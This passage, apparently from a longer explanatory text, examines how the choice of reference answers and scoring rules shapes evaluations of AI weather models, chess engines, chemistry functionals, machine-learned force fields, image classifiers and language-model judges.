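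Over all land cases in 2020, the AI models beat HRES on wind at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. But on record-breaking cases, HRES had the smallest typical error for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in short forecasts. The result was the same in 2018.

The AI models underestimated heat on record-hot days and cold on record-cold days, and they predicted too few records overall. Their underestimates grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. HRES showed only a mild tendency of this kind for heat and wind. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the AI models have an "implicit ceiling" near the values of 1979 to 2017, which a model that solves physical equations lacks.

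### How selecting outcomes makes a perfect forecast look biased

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues replied in *Beyond the record* (October 2026) that growing underprediction is expected even without a ceiling, because of outcome selection. This is the mistake of keeping only the test cases whose results turned out a certain way, as the mayor did when she complained about her two dry days.

Suppose the weather on a certain afternoon is uncertain, and the true distribution of the temperature is normal with a mean of 41°C and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect forecast of the average is 41, and over many such afternoons its mean signed error is zero. If an evaluator keeps only the afternoons that ended above a threshold u, their average temperature is

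41 + φ(u − 41) / (1 − Φ(u − 41))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the share of it below a given point. The forecast is still 41.

| Outcomes kept | Average outcome (°C) | Apparent bias of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.0 | 0 |
| Above 40 | 41.3 | −0.3 |
| Above 42 | 42.5 | −1.5 |
| Above 43 | 43.4 | −2.4 |
| Above 44 | 44.3 | −3.3 |

The apparent bias grows by about 0.9 for each further degree, close to the straight line that Zhang and colleagues found. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for any distribution, the bias never shrinks as the threshold rises. The forecast averages over both the kept and the discarded outcomes, so it must lie below the average of those kept. Raising the threshold discards the lowest of the remaining outcomes, so the gap can only grow or stay the same. The proof holds for a fixed state of knowledge, so real error curves,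 which pool many places and dates, need not follow it exactly.

The argument applies to GraphCast and similar models because a network that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. But the argument doesn't explain why HRES had a smaller bias. Single forecasts drawn at random from the same perfect distribution would also average 41, whatever happened afterwards, and would look just as biased. Its bias might have been smaller because HRES had better information about the coming weather, predicted extremes too often, or was scored against a ground truth that was easier to match.

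There is evidence for the second of these causes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that HRES forecasts record-breaking events much more often than the AI models do. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' comparison of two-day forecasts for 2020, with ERA5 as the ground truth, HRES predicted 43% of the wind records that occurred, but only 25% of the records it forecast came true. GraphCast predicted 22% of the records that occurred, and 62% of its forecast records came true. Scoring only the records that occurred counts misses but not false alarms.

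Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the test on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the old record. HRES still performed better.

#### Information and amplitude

A forecast can be too mild and still informative. If a model forecasts 38°C whenever the true temperature is 41°C, a user can correct the forecast by adding 3°C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) therefore uses the same statistical fit to convert every model's single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. After this step, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that the fit uses the evaluation data, so a forecaster might not achieve the same gain on future records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather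 Forecasts for Extremes?* finds a smaller difference. All the models it compares contain similar information, and their rankings differ between scores largely because each score penalises different calibration errors.

### Scores that count misses and false alarms

A fairer test uses probability forecasts and includes every case. It needs a proper score, a scoring rule on which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true probabilities. Van Velthoven and colleagues used two such scores.

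The Brier score measures the error in a forecast's probability for an event. If the forecast gives the event a probability p, and o is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (p − o)², so lower is better. Suppose the old record in the example above was 40°C. The forecast then gives an 84% chance of a new record, so the score is 0.03 if the record is broken and 0.71 if it isn't.

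The second score also judges by how much. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F(z), the stated probability of a value no higher than z, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value x. The threshold-weighted version counts only the part above a threshold u:

score = ∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

The term 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Raising every forecast and observed value below u to u, then computing the ordinary score, gives the same result. For the forecast in the example, with u = 40, the score is 1.45 if the temperature reaches 43. It is 0.60 if there is no record, whether the day ends at 39 or at 30. The score therefore penalizes both an unnecessary warning and a record above the forecast's likely range. It stays proper because the evaluator fixes u from historical data, before the outcome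 is known.

### Four ensembles beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues applied these scores to four machine-learned ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. Each produces 32 to 64 possible forecasts instead of one average. The test covered land outside Antarctica in 2022, on a 1.5-degree grid, with forecasts 2 to 10 days ahead. The team took the records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021. They also set thresholds beyond the record by k standard deviations of the yearly extremes for that place and month, raising k in steps.

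The table shows by how many percent each AI ensemble improved on the threshold-weighted score of IFS-ENS. Negative numbers mean that it did worse.

| Test | At the old record (k = 0) | Far beyond it (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18.0 to 34.4 | 55.1 to 61.7 |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 1.9 to 10.1 | 26.0 to 45.8 |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 33.7 to 40.6 | 20.0 to 41.5 |
| Cold, 10 days ahead | 8.9 to 16.8 | U-Cast −3.6, the others positive |
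| Wind, 2 days ahead | GenCast-mini −29.1, the others 15.7 to 18.9 | GenCast-mini −36.5, the others positive |
| Wind, 10 days ahead | GenCast-mini negative, the others positive | Only ArchesWeatherGen positive |

If the AI models were generally unable to forecast values above the old record, their scores relative to IFS-ENS should have worsened as k increased. For heat, they improved. The wind results are weaker. At 10 days and k = 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were 4.6% and 4.8% worse than IFS-ENS on this score, and WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 20.8% worse.

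The numbers at k = 2 are based on very few events. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time had heat that extreme, compared with 203 for cold and 200 for wind, and neighbouring cells may be part of the same heatwave. The other cases still test for false alarms, but they can't show how well a model predicts a record-shattering day.

Much of the improvement for heat came from days without a record, including about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain two days ahead at k = 0. At k = 2, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than IFS-ENS on the 28 cases themselves and made up for it with fewer false alarms. Assigning a low probability to something that doesn't happen is part of good forecasting, but it does little to show whether the model would have warned of the worst heatwave. The cold results are more convincing in this respect, because two days ahead at k = 2 all four AI ensembles also did better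 than IFS-ENS on the records that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average tail score on those records was 0.38 K, compared with 0.74 K for IFS-ENS.

#### The ratio of forecast to observed records

Another check divides the average forecast probability of a record by the share of cases in which one occurred. A ratio above 1 means that a system forecasts records too often. For heat records forecast two days ahead with k = 2, the ratio was 8.31 for the physical ensemble (IFS-ENS), 2.52 for GenCast-mini, 2.22 for U-Cast, 0.68 for WeatherNext 2 and 0.64 for ArchesWeatherGen. The physical ensemble's overprediction of these records accounts for part of the growing AI advantage.

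Opposite errors can cancel in the ratio, as with the 30% and 10% forecasts for groups A and B, so a ratio of 1 would not have shown that a system was right. For rare events, such errors barely change even the Brier score. If the true chance of a record is 2% everywhere and a model forecasts 4% for half of the land and 0% for the other half, the score rises only from 0.0196 to 0.0200.

### Rankings that reverse with the source of truth

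Measuring a forecast's error requires a record of the actual weather, and no source provides one without error for every point on Earth. ERA5 is one reconstruction, and HRES-fc0, the atmospheric state from which each HRES forecast starts, is another. Evaluating against ERA5 may favour the many AI models trained on it, while evaluating against HRES-fc0 may favour HRES, which comes from the same system.

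Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how much this matters by re-examining the 2020 forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They kept the forecasts and the selected records fixed and changed only the values they measured the errors against. The table gives the root mean square error two days ahead, on records selected with ERA5.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (K) | Heat, against HRES-fc0 (K) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
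|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat records, HRES ranks last of the four models when scored against ERA5 and first when scored against HRES-fc0. Its ranking reverses in the same way for cold records and for temperature over all cases, so the cause isn't specific to extremes. The heat reversal also remains when the comparison includes only cases where HRES and an AI model both forecast a record, which removes outcome selection. The records themselves also differ between the two datasets. ERA5 has 7,754 heat records in this sample and HRES-fc0 has 4,102, but only 2,548 appear in both.

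This helps to explain the result of Zhang and colleagues. In their main comparison, they measured HRES against HRES-fc0 and the AI models against ERA5. To check this choice, they measured all the models against HRES-fc0. In neither case did they measure HRES against ERA5, and HRES does badly on temperature by that measure. But their check has the strength of using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather made for operational use, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues used the versions that start from ERA5.

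HRES has the smallest error on observed wind records whichever source is used as ground truth, so this part of the original finding holds. But the result still depends on which records are selected, because on wind records that both HRES and an AI model forecast, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5.

The ensembles' results also depend on which dataset is used as the truth. Against HRES-fc0, three of the four AI ensembles generally lost their advantage for heat at the old record, although they mostly regained it further out. Over all temperature cases two days ahead, WeatherNext 2, which was tuned on HRES-fc0 and started its forecasts from that dataset, had a CRPS 30.6% better than that of IFS-ENS, while the other three were 43 to 61% worse than IFS-ENS. Every test took its record thresholds from ERA5, which may have put IFS-ENS at a disadvantage because its climate is slightly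 different.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared heat forecasts from AI ensembles with those from the physics-based ensemble IFS-ENS, both raw and statistically corrected. The AI ensembles did better in every region and at every lead time tested, including for record-breaking heat. Station observations, which come from neither kind of model, confirmed the result. For heat, this is the strongest evidence against a general ceiling on AI forecasts.

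### Cyclones again, and storms made to order

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, returned to tropical cyclones with newer models. They forecast 178 storms of at least hurricane strength and judged each ensemble by the probability it gave to where the storm went. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat IFS-ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored.

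FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak cyclone winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the average peak wind in IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of HRES-fc0. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, and the AI models' winds and pressures remained close to ERA5's values even after tuning on HRES-fc0. The weak winds may therefore come from the training data rather than from an inability to extrapolate. Both models nearly reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in HRES-fc0.

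In the storms of 2021 to 2023, another AI model, FourCastNet 3, had a smaller average bias in peak wind than GenCast for about the first six days, but GenCast had the better CRPS around the cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues warn that the average bias can be small even when errors on individual storms offset each other, so the smaller bias alone is weak evidence that FourCastNet 3 predicted the winds accurately.

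The study also includes only storms that formed and reached hurricane strength, so it leaves out cyclones that a model predicted but that never formed. AI models don't predict tracks better in every comparison. Chalumeau and colleagues cite TCBench, a benchmark in which an American physical ensemble had better track scores than the AI ensembles, though with different models and seasons.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) also withheld the strongest events, but they tested a generative model. StormGen takes the first hours of a storm in southeast Texas and generates many possible continuations. The 96 withheld storm windows had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, and included Hurricane Harvey of 2017. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the generated versions came within a factor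 of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall.

This looks like the extrapolation that FourCastNet failed to achieve, but the task was easier because the team told StormGen to produce an extreme storm. The Harvey test also shows a bias toward too much rain. Given one hour of rain, the median 24-hour forecast for two watersheds north of downtown Houston was 268 mm, compared with a reference value of 168 mm. The paper's claims about flood planning deserve less weight because it reports two different results. In one passage, coverage of flood responses from 12 historical storms improves from 60% to 76%, and in another it improves from 72.4% to 96.6%. The paper also says that the scenarios added in the second case were altered historical storms used in place of StormGen's output.

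### What remains disputed

*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), also from October, still describes weakness on unprecedented extremes as a fundamental limitation of AI weather models. Wessel and colleagues attribute many such reports to unsuitable scoring, particularly comparing single forecasts that aim at different quantities. The evidence now favours Wessel and colleagues on heat, at least for ensembles, but is divided on wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues can't say whether the remaining wind errors come from the design of the models. Their test covers one year, on a grid too coarse to show gusts or local peaks.

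The two sides have also tested different kinds of novelty. A record-hot afternoon in one grid cell may resemble afternoons elsewhere in a global model's training data, as Dubai's rain resembled rain in other places. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones across the whole tropics from the training data, so their networks had no comparable examples to learn from. Neither Van Velthoven and colleagues nor Chalumeau and colleagues retrained an ensemble this way, so good scores on local records don't show how these ensembles would handle an event with no counterpart anywhere in the training data.

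## What makes a reference answer independent

A test compares a model's prediction with a reference answer, which usually has errors too. The score depends on how those errors relate to the model's, which is why the ranking of weather models on heat records could reverse when a different reference was used.

Let m be the model's signed error and r the reference's, both measured from the true value. The disagreement that a test can observe is

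prediction − reference = m − r

Let m be the AI system's error and r the reference answer's error. If a common cause adds the same amount s to both, then m = s + m′ and r = s + r′, where m′ and r′ are the remaining errors, and the two answers differ by m′ − r′. The shared error s cancels, however large it is, and adding more test cases won't reveal it.

Suppose the courier firm's phone app starts timing when the van leaves the depot, so it misses 6 minutes of loading. The log records a 20 km trip that really takes 70 minutes as 64, and a model trained on the log predicts 65. The model is 1 minute too high compared with the log, but its true error is −5 minutes, made up of the −6 it learned from the log and +1 of its own. If someone at the depot times the trip with a stopwatch and gets 71 minutes, the model's prediction differs from the stopwatch time by −6 minutes, which is the model's error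 of −5 minus the stopwatch's error of +1. The stopwatch time is slightly wrong too, but it includes the loading, so it can reveal the error the model learned from the log.

A reference answer is independent if its source does not share errors with the model, its training labels or its tuning data. Independence therefore depends on the model as well as the reference. The log would be an independent reference for a model built from road maps and speed limits. Geological evidence of glacial temperatures was independent of CESM2 but not of its revision, PaleoCalibr.

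Whether a reference answer is independent also depends on the question. SHiELD's output was the right reference for testing whether the emulator ACE2-SHiELD imitated SHiELD, but the same tests couldn't have revealed a fault in SHiELD's physics.

### Noisy references and biased rankings

Over many cases, the mean squared disagreement is

E[(m − r)²] = E[m²] + E[r²] − 2E[mr]

If the reference's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the model's, the last term is zero. The reference's errors then add the same amount, E[r²], to every model's expected score. Each model looks worse than it is, but the expected ranking is correct.

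Correlated errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 3 minutes for the reference, 4 for model A and 5 for model B, and all the errors average zero. If the reference's errors are independent of both models' errors, A scores √(16 + 9) = 5.0 against it and B scores √(25 + 9) = 5.8. If B's errors instead have a correlation of 0.8 with the reference's, B scores √(34 − 24) = 3.2 and appears much more accurate than A. An inaccurate but independent reference can therefore be more useful for choosing between models than an accurate one that shares errors with some of them.

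### Five kinds of reference

The table ranks references by how hard it is for them to share an error with a model.

| Reference | Example | How it could share an error |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or exact solution | Table of solved chess endgames | Only through a mistake in the proof or the program |
| Direct measurement | Thermometer at a weather station | The same instrument also supplied training data |
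| More exact theory | High-level quantum calculation of a molecule's energy | Both theories use the same approximation |
| Expert judgement | Panel that reviews image labels | The experts follow the original labels or see the model's answer |
| Another model | Second network of a different design | Both learned from the same data |

This order is only rough, and it doesn't rank reference answers by accuracy, because a good calculation can be more precise than a poor measurement. A direct measurement can also differ from a prediction when neither is wrong. For example, a thermometer records the temperature at one spot, while a weather model predicts an average for a grid cell. Measurements also aren't always completely separate from the training data. Wessel and colleagues checked AI heat forecasts against station observations, but the training data, ERA5, also draws on observations.

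References near the top of the table also tend to cover fewer cases. According to University of Alberta (2024) lecture slides on chess, Go and shogi, it is generally not possible to estimate how close programs are to perfect play, because openings and middle games are too complicated and exact answers exist only for certain endgames.

### Chess endgames with known answers

Researchers have solved all chess endgames with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. They store the results in tablebases, which give the outcome of each position if both sides play perfectly and the moves that achieve it. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts these with chess engines, which find strong moves in any position but usually can't guarantee that the moves are correct. A tablebase has no errors, so r is zero and the measured error is the model's true error.

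Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network has two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimates who will win from a position. The full program also searches ahead, exploring the move with the highest Q + U at each step. Q is the average of the values found after that move so far, and U is a bonus for moves with a high policy probability but few visits.

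The team tested every distinct three- and four-piece position, in nine types of endgame, in which a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win counted as correct. They compared a strong network with an early version of it after only 60 training updates. The table adds up their counts for the six four-piece endgames, which contain 20.6 million positions.

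| Network | Mistakes by the policy alone | Mistakes with a search of 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

With search, the strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames and about one mistake per 29,000 positions in the four-piece endgames. These rates weight all positions equally, so they aren't the rates one would see in real games, which reach some positions far more often than others. In the queen-against-rook endgame, the policy made more mistakes in positions whose depth (the number of moves to checkmate) was rare. With search, the remaining mistakes were all at the greater depths.

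#### When policy and value disagree

Haque and colleagues examined individual positions to see how the two outputs interact. The table compares a winning move with a move that only draws, and each cell lists the winning move's number first.

| Position | Policy (win, draw) | Value (win, draw) | Move chosen after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen move | 0.097, 0.107 | 0.348, 0.007 | Correct after a few steps |
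| First king move | 0.284, 0.323 | 0.850, 0.914 | Wrong until about 12,000 steps |
| Second king move | 0.073, 0.070 | 0.271, 0.283 | Wrong in a small search, correct in a larger one |
| Pawn move | 0.356, 0.348 | 0.105, 0.146 | Wrong at 1,600 steps, correct from 2,700 |

In the queen position, a good value estimate overrides the policy's error, so a test of the final move would miss that error. In the last two positions, the policy alone chooses correctly, but a short search makes the choice worse because the value estimate is wrong. Deeper search corrects all of these errors because the positions further ahead are easier to evaluate.

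Averaging in Q relies on offsetting errors. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, argues that errors in the network's evaluations tend to cancel out when the search averages over many positions. They cancel only if some evaluations are too high and others too low. If the network overrates most of the positions that follow a drawing move, averaging doesn't remove the error. This may be why the first king position needed so many steps.

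Haque and colleagues left a full test of the value output to later work. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports one for a game small enough to check every legal position. AlphaZero learned to play it optimally, but its values were often wrong, especially for positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions the policy picked a winning move while the value predicted a loss. A record of wins would not have revealed these errors. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), which checks play in Connect Four and Chomp against exact solutions, points out that such errors spread to later training, because the search uses the network's estimates to produce the training targets.

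#### Grading one engine with another

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested the networks of these two leading chess engines on endgames with three to five pieces. In winning positions with a rook against a pawn, Stockfish's network on its own chose a wrong move in 3.6% of cases and Leela's in 1.2%. Using one engine as the answer key for the other would therefore be risky, since Stockfish's network would make three times as many mistakes here as the network it was grading. A search of 400 positions greatly reduced the mistakes of both.

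The exact answers also revealed a weak subgroup, the drawn positions in queen against rook. Leela's network made mistakes in 4.6% of them, compared with 0.8% of the winning positions. The overall error rate was still 1.0% because only about one position in twenty is a draw.

### Random molecules and a more exact theory

The energy of a molecule follows from the Schrödinger equation, which can be solved exactly only for the smallest systems. Chemists mostly use density functional theory (DFT), which computes the energy from the density of the electrons. DFT is exact in principle, but nobody knows the formula for one part of the energy, so chemists use an approximate formula, called a functional, and often fit its parameters to known energies. Coupled-cluster theory takes much more computation, but it approaches the exact answer as one includes more terms. It doesn't depend on the fitted formula,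 so it makes a good reference for DFT. Both methods can be inaccurate for molecules whose electrons have no single dominant arrangement, so their errors aren't always unrelated.

Gasevic, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Chemical Space Exploration with Artificial "Mindless" Molecules*, built a test from molecules generated by a program rather than chosen by chemists. The program places atoms at random and then adjusts their positions until the structure is stable. The resulting set, MB2061, contains 2,061 molecules and coupled-cluster energies for reactions in which hydrogen breaks them down. The structures lie outside the usual range of chemistry, so a functional whose errors cancel for familiar molecules should have difficulty with them.

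The researchers found no consistent relationship between how a functional had been fitted and how accurate it was, although they had expected functionals with many fitted parameters to do badly. Accuracy depended more on how much detail about the electrons a functional uses. Chemists rank functionals by this detail on a "Jacob's ladder", and those on higher rungs did better. The best functional, ωB97X-2, contains fitted parameters and had a mean absolute error of 8.4 kcal/mol. The error for r²SCAN-3c, which takes less computation, was 19.6 kcal/mol. Both are far above 1 kcal/mol, which chemists usually call chemical accuracy.

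This counts against the simple idea that heavy fitting leads to offsetting errors that unusual inputs will expose. A fit to sufficiently varied data may determine the parameters well enough. But the test covers only reaction energies, which are differences between the energies of the products and the starting materials. Any error common to both cancels, just as a shared error cancels in m − r. Breaking down an odd molecule changes many of its bonds, which should limit this cancellation but not remove it.

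#### Potentials that learn from DFT

MB2061 also provides a reference for machine-learned interatomic potentials (or force fields), which are emulators that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Most learn from DFT calculations. Medford and Sholl (2026), in *Replacing Quantum Chemistry With Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, expect them to make calculations at DFT accuracy up to a million times faster.

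A test that uses DFT as its reference is also limited by DFT's accuracy. If a functional puts a reaction energy 8 kcal/mol too high and a potential trained on it puts it 9 too high, the measured error is 1. Against a coupled-cluster reference without the functional's error, it would be 9. In *MLIP Arena*, Chiang, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) criticise existing benchmarks for relying too much on errors measured against particular DFT references. The comparison by Gasevic and colleagues includes several machine-learned potentials, and its reference doesn't come from the functional they were trained on.

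A test with a DFT reference can still show whether a potential reproduces DFT results beyond its training data. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) trains potentials on some molecules and tests them on others. It chooses the training molecules so that, in principle, they contain enough information to predict the rest.

### Checking a second quantity

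Another way to expose cancellation is to check a quantity that the developers didn't tune. DFT produces an electron density as well as an energy, and the error in the energy has two parts:

energy error = (E′[n′] − E′[n]) + (E′[n] − E[n])

Here E is the exact energy formula and n the exact density, while E′ and n′ are their approximations. The first part of the error comes from using the wrong density, and the second from using the wrong formula. The first part is never positive, because the calculation chooses the density that makes E′ as low as possible. It therefore offsets the second part whenever the second is positive, so an accurate energy doesn't show that either part is small.

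*Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional* (Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues, 2017) compared the densities from 128 functionals with coupled-cluster densities for 14 atoms and ions with two, four or ten electrons. Densities and energies both improved until the early 2000s. After that, energies kept improving, but the densities from many new functionals got worse. Medvedev and colleagues attributed this to functionals that gave up known physical constraints to gain flexibility in fitting.

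Kepp (2017) objected in a published comment that the conclusion rested on very small, compact systems, many of them highly charged ions, and that the trend didn't matter for chemistry. An exact functional would have to be right for these ions too, so the test fairly measures distance from exactness. It is much weaker evidence about how a functional will perform on ordinary molecules.

Brorsen, Yang and colleagues (2017) responded to this concern by testing 90 functionals on two-atom molecules and examining the density in the bonding region. In one widely used class of functionals developed since 2000, energies were fairly uniform in accuracy, while densities varied widely. This result resembles underspecification, since functionals with similar scores on one quantity differed on another, but it doesn't confirm a general decline.

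Together with the results for random molecules, this suggests that checking a new quantity can reveal errors that testing on new inputs misses. The comparison is indirect, because the studies tested different functionals on very different systems.

Checking a second quantity can also show where an error comes from. *Geometry, Not Energy Surface, Drives the Neutral MLIP–DFT Gap* tested a machine-learned potential called UMA on 5,565 pairs of molecules that attract each other without forming a chemical bond. For uncharged pairs, replacing the potential's energies with DFT energies at the same atomic positions left a mean absolute error of 1.64 kcal/mol. Letting DFT adjust the positions as well reduced the error to 1.44 kcal/mol. Most of the gap between the potential and DFT therefore came from the positions rather than the energies.

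### Expert review of image labels

ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and each test image originally had a single label. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) cite estimates in *When does dough become a bagel?* that 5.83% of the labels are wrong and that about a fifth of the images have more than one valid label. They reviewed every apparent mistake that ViT-3B, a large image classifier, made on 20,000 test images for which earlier researchers had listed several acceptable labels.

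A panel of five people examined the model's 676 apparent mistakes, discussed disagreements and voted. They found that 298 were correct, unclear or the result of a faulty label, and the model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. Of the remaining 378 mistakes, about 41% were major ones that would be obvious to anyone who understood the classes.

The team repeated the review on ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers followed the original collection procedure. The model made more than 900 apparent mistakes there that nobody had reviewed. In 47 of a random sample of 100, the model's answer was correct or the label was problematic. With a sample this small, that share is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, but it is close to the 44% for the original images. Without the review, an evaluator would have counted nearly twice as many errors as the model made.

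#### Reviewing only the disagreements

The panel reviewed only disagreements between m and r, so it never looked at images where the models gave the same wrong answer as the label. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images have wrong labels. A model gives the true class for 30 of these and repeats the wrong label for the other 20. It also makes 50 mistakes on the 950 correctly labelled images.

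| Reference | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 900 + 20 | 92% |
| Labels after a review of apparent mistakes | 950 | 95% |
| True classes | 900 + 30 | 93% |

The original labels understate the model's accuracy by one point, and the review overstates it by two. Reviewing a random sample of the apparent successes would show how large the overstatement is. Such an error could matter for ImageNet because its training and test labels come from the same process, so a model can learn the labellers' habitual mistakes.

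A review based on one model's answers can also disadvantage the next model. After the panel had corrected the labels for ViT-3B, a second model, Greedy Soups, scored 98.1%, only 0.2 points higher. But 198 of Greedy Soups' answers were new, and nobody had judged them. The panel found that 92 of these were correct or had problematic labels, which raised the model's accuracy to 98.6% and its lead to 0.7 points.

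The experts weren't fully independent of the original labels or of the models. They used the test images to decide where one class ends and another begins, even where this differed from their own understanding. They could also see the model's answer while judging an image, which may have made a borderline answer seem more reasonable. But they did look for outside evidence. They confirmed that one yellow car was a taxi, for example, by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and searching for pictures of taxis there.

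### Models that check other models

When no better reference exists, researchers sometimes compare several models with each other. The TEA Challenge 2023 did this for machine-learned force fields, as Poltavsky, Charkin-Gorbulin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Crash testing machine learning force fields for molecules, materials, and interfaces*. Developers of five designs trained their models on identical data, with limited information about how the organisers had produced the data. The organisers then froze the models and ran simulations with all of them under the same conditions.

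Some parts of the challenge were out-of-distribution tests with DFT reference answers. For a small protein fragment of 42 atoms, the organisers split the structures into the most compact 70% and the more extended 30%. Developers trained on one group and predicted the other. For a larger fragment, the organisers took 200 short simulations, each starting from a different shape, and withheld 75 from the training data.

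Another task involved a flat molecule resting on a sheet of graphene, where the forces inside each part are strong but the force between them is weak. A model could have a small average error on individual atoms and still get the weak force wrong, so the organisers also checked the sum of the forces on all the molecule's atoms. The internal forces cancel in this sum, so only the force from the graphene remains.

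DFT often took too much computation to check the long simulations. Poltavsky and colleagues argue that if models of different designs produce the same result, it is probably correct, and that disagreement means at least one may be wrong. The second claim is stronger than the first, because all five designs learned from the same DFT data and could agree on an error in the functional or on a wrong guess about structures missing from the data. The second part of *Crash testing machine learning force fields for molecules, materials, and interfaces*, which also uses experiments as a reference where possible, reports that weak long-range forces remained difficult for every design, so agreement between the models offers little reassurance about how well they handle those forces.

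A model can also be checked against itself. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested whether the chess program Leela gives equivalent positions the same evaluation. For positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win, so if the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and applied seven random symmetries to each. The test needs no reference answer, so it works even where no tablebase exists. But if Leela overrates a position and its mirror image by the same amount, the errors cancel in the comparison and the test misses them.

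#### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, particularly for open-ended questions with no answer key. The models learn from much of the same text, so the grading model may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that different models often make the same errors. On one leaderboard's data, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed.

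Suppose a judge and a candidate are both wrong on the same 10 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 6 of them. If the judge accepts every answer that matches its own, it marks 6 wrong answers as correct. A panel of judges won't necessarily catch them, because the other judges may have learned the same mistakes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes were, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Judges tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them, so the bias extends beyond a model's own answers. The study also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the exact figures may have changed. An evaluator can check a current judge by having it grade responses to questions with exact or measured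 answers and counting how many wrong responses it accepts from each candidate.

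## Whether benchmark accuracy already predicts accuracy elsewhere

Distant tests with independent answers take a lot of work, and they would add little if ordinary benchmark scores already showed which model would do best under new conditions. For image classifiers, these scores often do. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on the original test against their accuracy on data from elsewhere, the points often lie close to a rising line. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, is the best evidence that distant tests are unnecessary.

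### Two rebuilt test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the same large collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new images from the photo site Flickr, using paid online workers to pick out pictures that showed the right class. They then used both the old and new images to test models from about a decade of research.

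The models lost 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their order hardly changed. In percent, the fitted lines were

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 · old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new test. If later researchers had merely tuned their models to the old test images, their gains should have been smaller on the new images.

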